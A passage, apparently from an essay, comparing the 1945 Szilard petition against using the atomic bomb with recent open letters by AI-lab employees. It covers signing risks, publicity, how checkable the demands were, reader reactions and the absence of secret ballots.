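| Attitude of those in charge | Groves was hostile | OpenAI had only just dropped its gagging clause | OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |
| Official response | The War Department never forwarded it | California passed a limited law, and federal bills are pending | The Pentagon found another supplier | The President dismissed calls for a slowdown |

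The 70 scientists put their names to a petition their superiors disliked, in wartime, with security officers in the building. The four OpenAI employees of 2024 also feared their employer, but they avoided the risk by signing anonymously. The closest modern equivalent in risk is signing the military letter by name as an OpenAI employee. Even then, an engineer who lost their job could have found another quickly, and didn't have to worry about the Espionage Act for signing a public statement.

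The AI letters were public from the start, so signing could bring approval from colleagues and strangers. This makes a signature weaker evidence of belief than one on Szilard's petition, whose signers had almost no audience to impress. But publicity also let the AI letters create common knowledge. Szilard's petition couldn't, because few people on the project could have known how many others agreed with them.

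The demands differed in how easy it is to tell whether the government met them. The petition set a condition for a decision that was weeks away, and people can still argue over whether the Potsdam Declaration satisfied it. The military letter named two uses that a contract could allow or forbid. *Pacing the Frontier* has no deadline and doesn't specify any tools, so an official could fund a study and claim to be meeting the request.

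One reader of thezvi's newsletter was reminded of the physicists who signed a letter against nuclear weapons and turned out not to be "a very important voice". He thought open letters from staff work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return in 2023. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such letters are useful because they give officials cover to act. The physicists' petition could hardly have done that, since the Army kept it secret. Truman probably never saw it, but Trump had to answer similar concerns in public within seven weeks of the July letter, even if he rejected them.

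None of the AI letters came with a secret ballot like the Met Lab's, which showed that many scientists who wanted restraint had not signed the petition. In July 2026 about 96 per cent of the staff in Trask's table had not signed on the first evening, and without a ballot nobody can say how many of them agreed with the letter.
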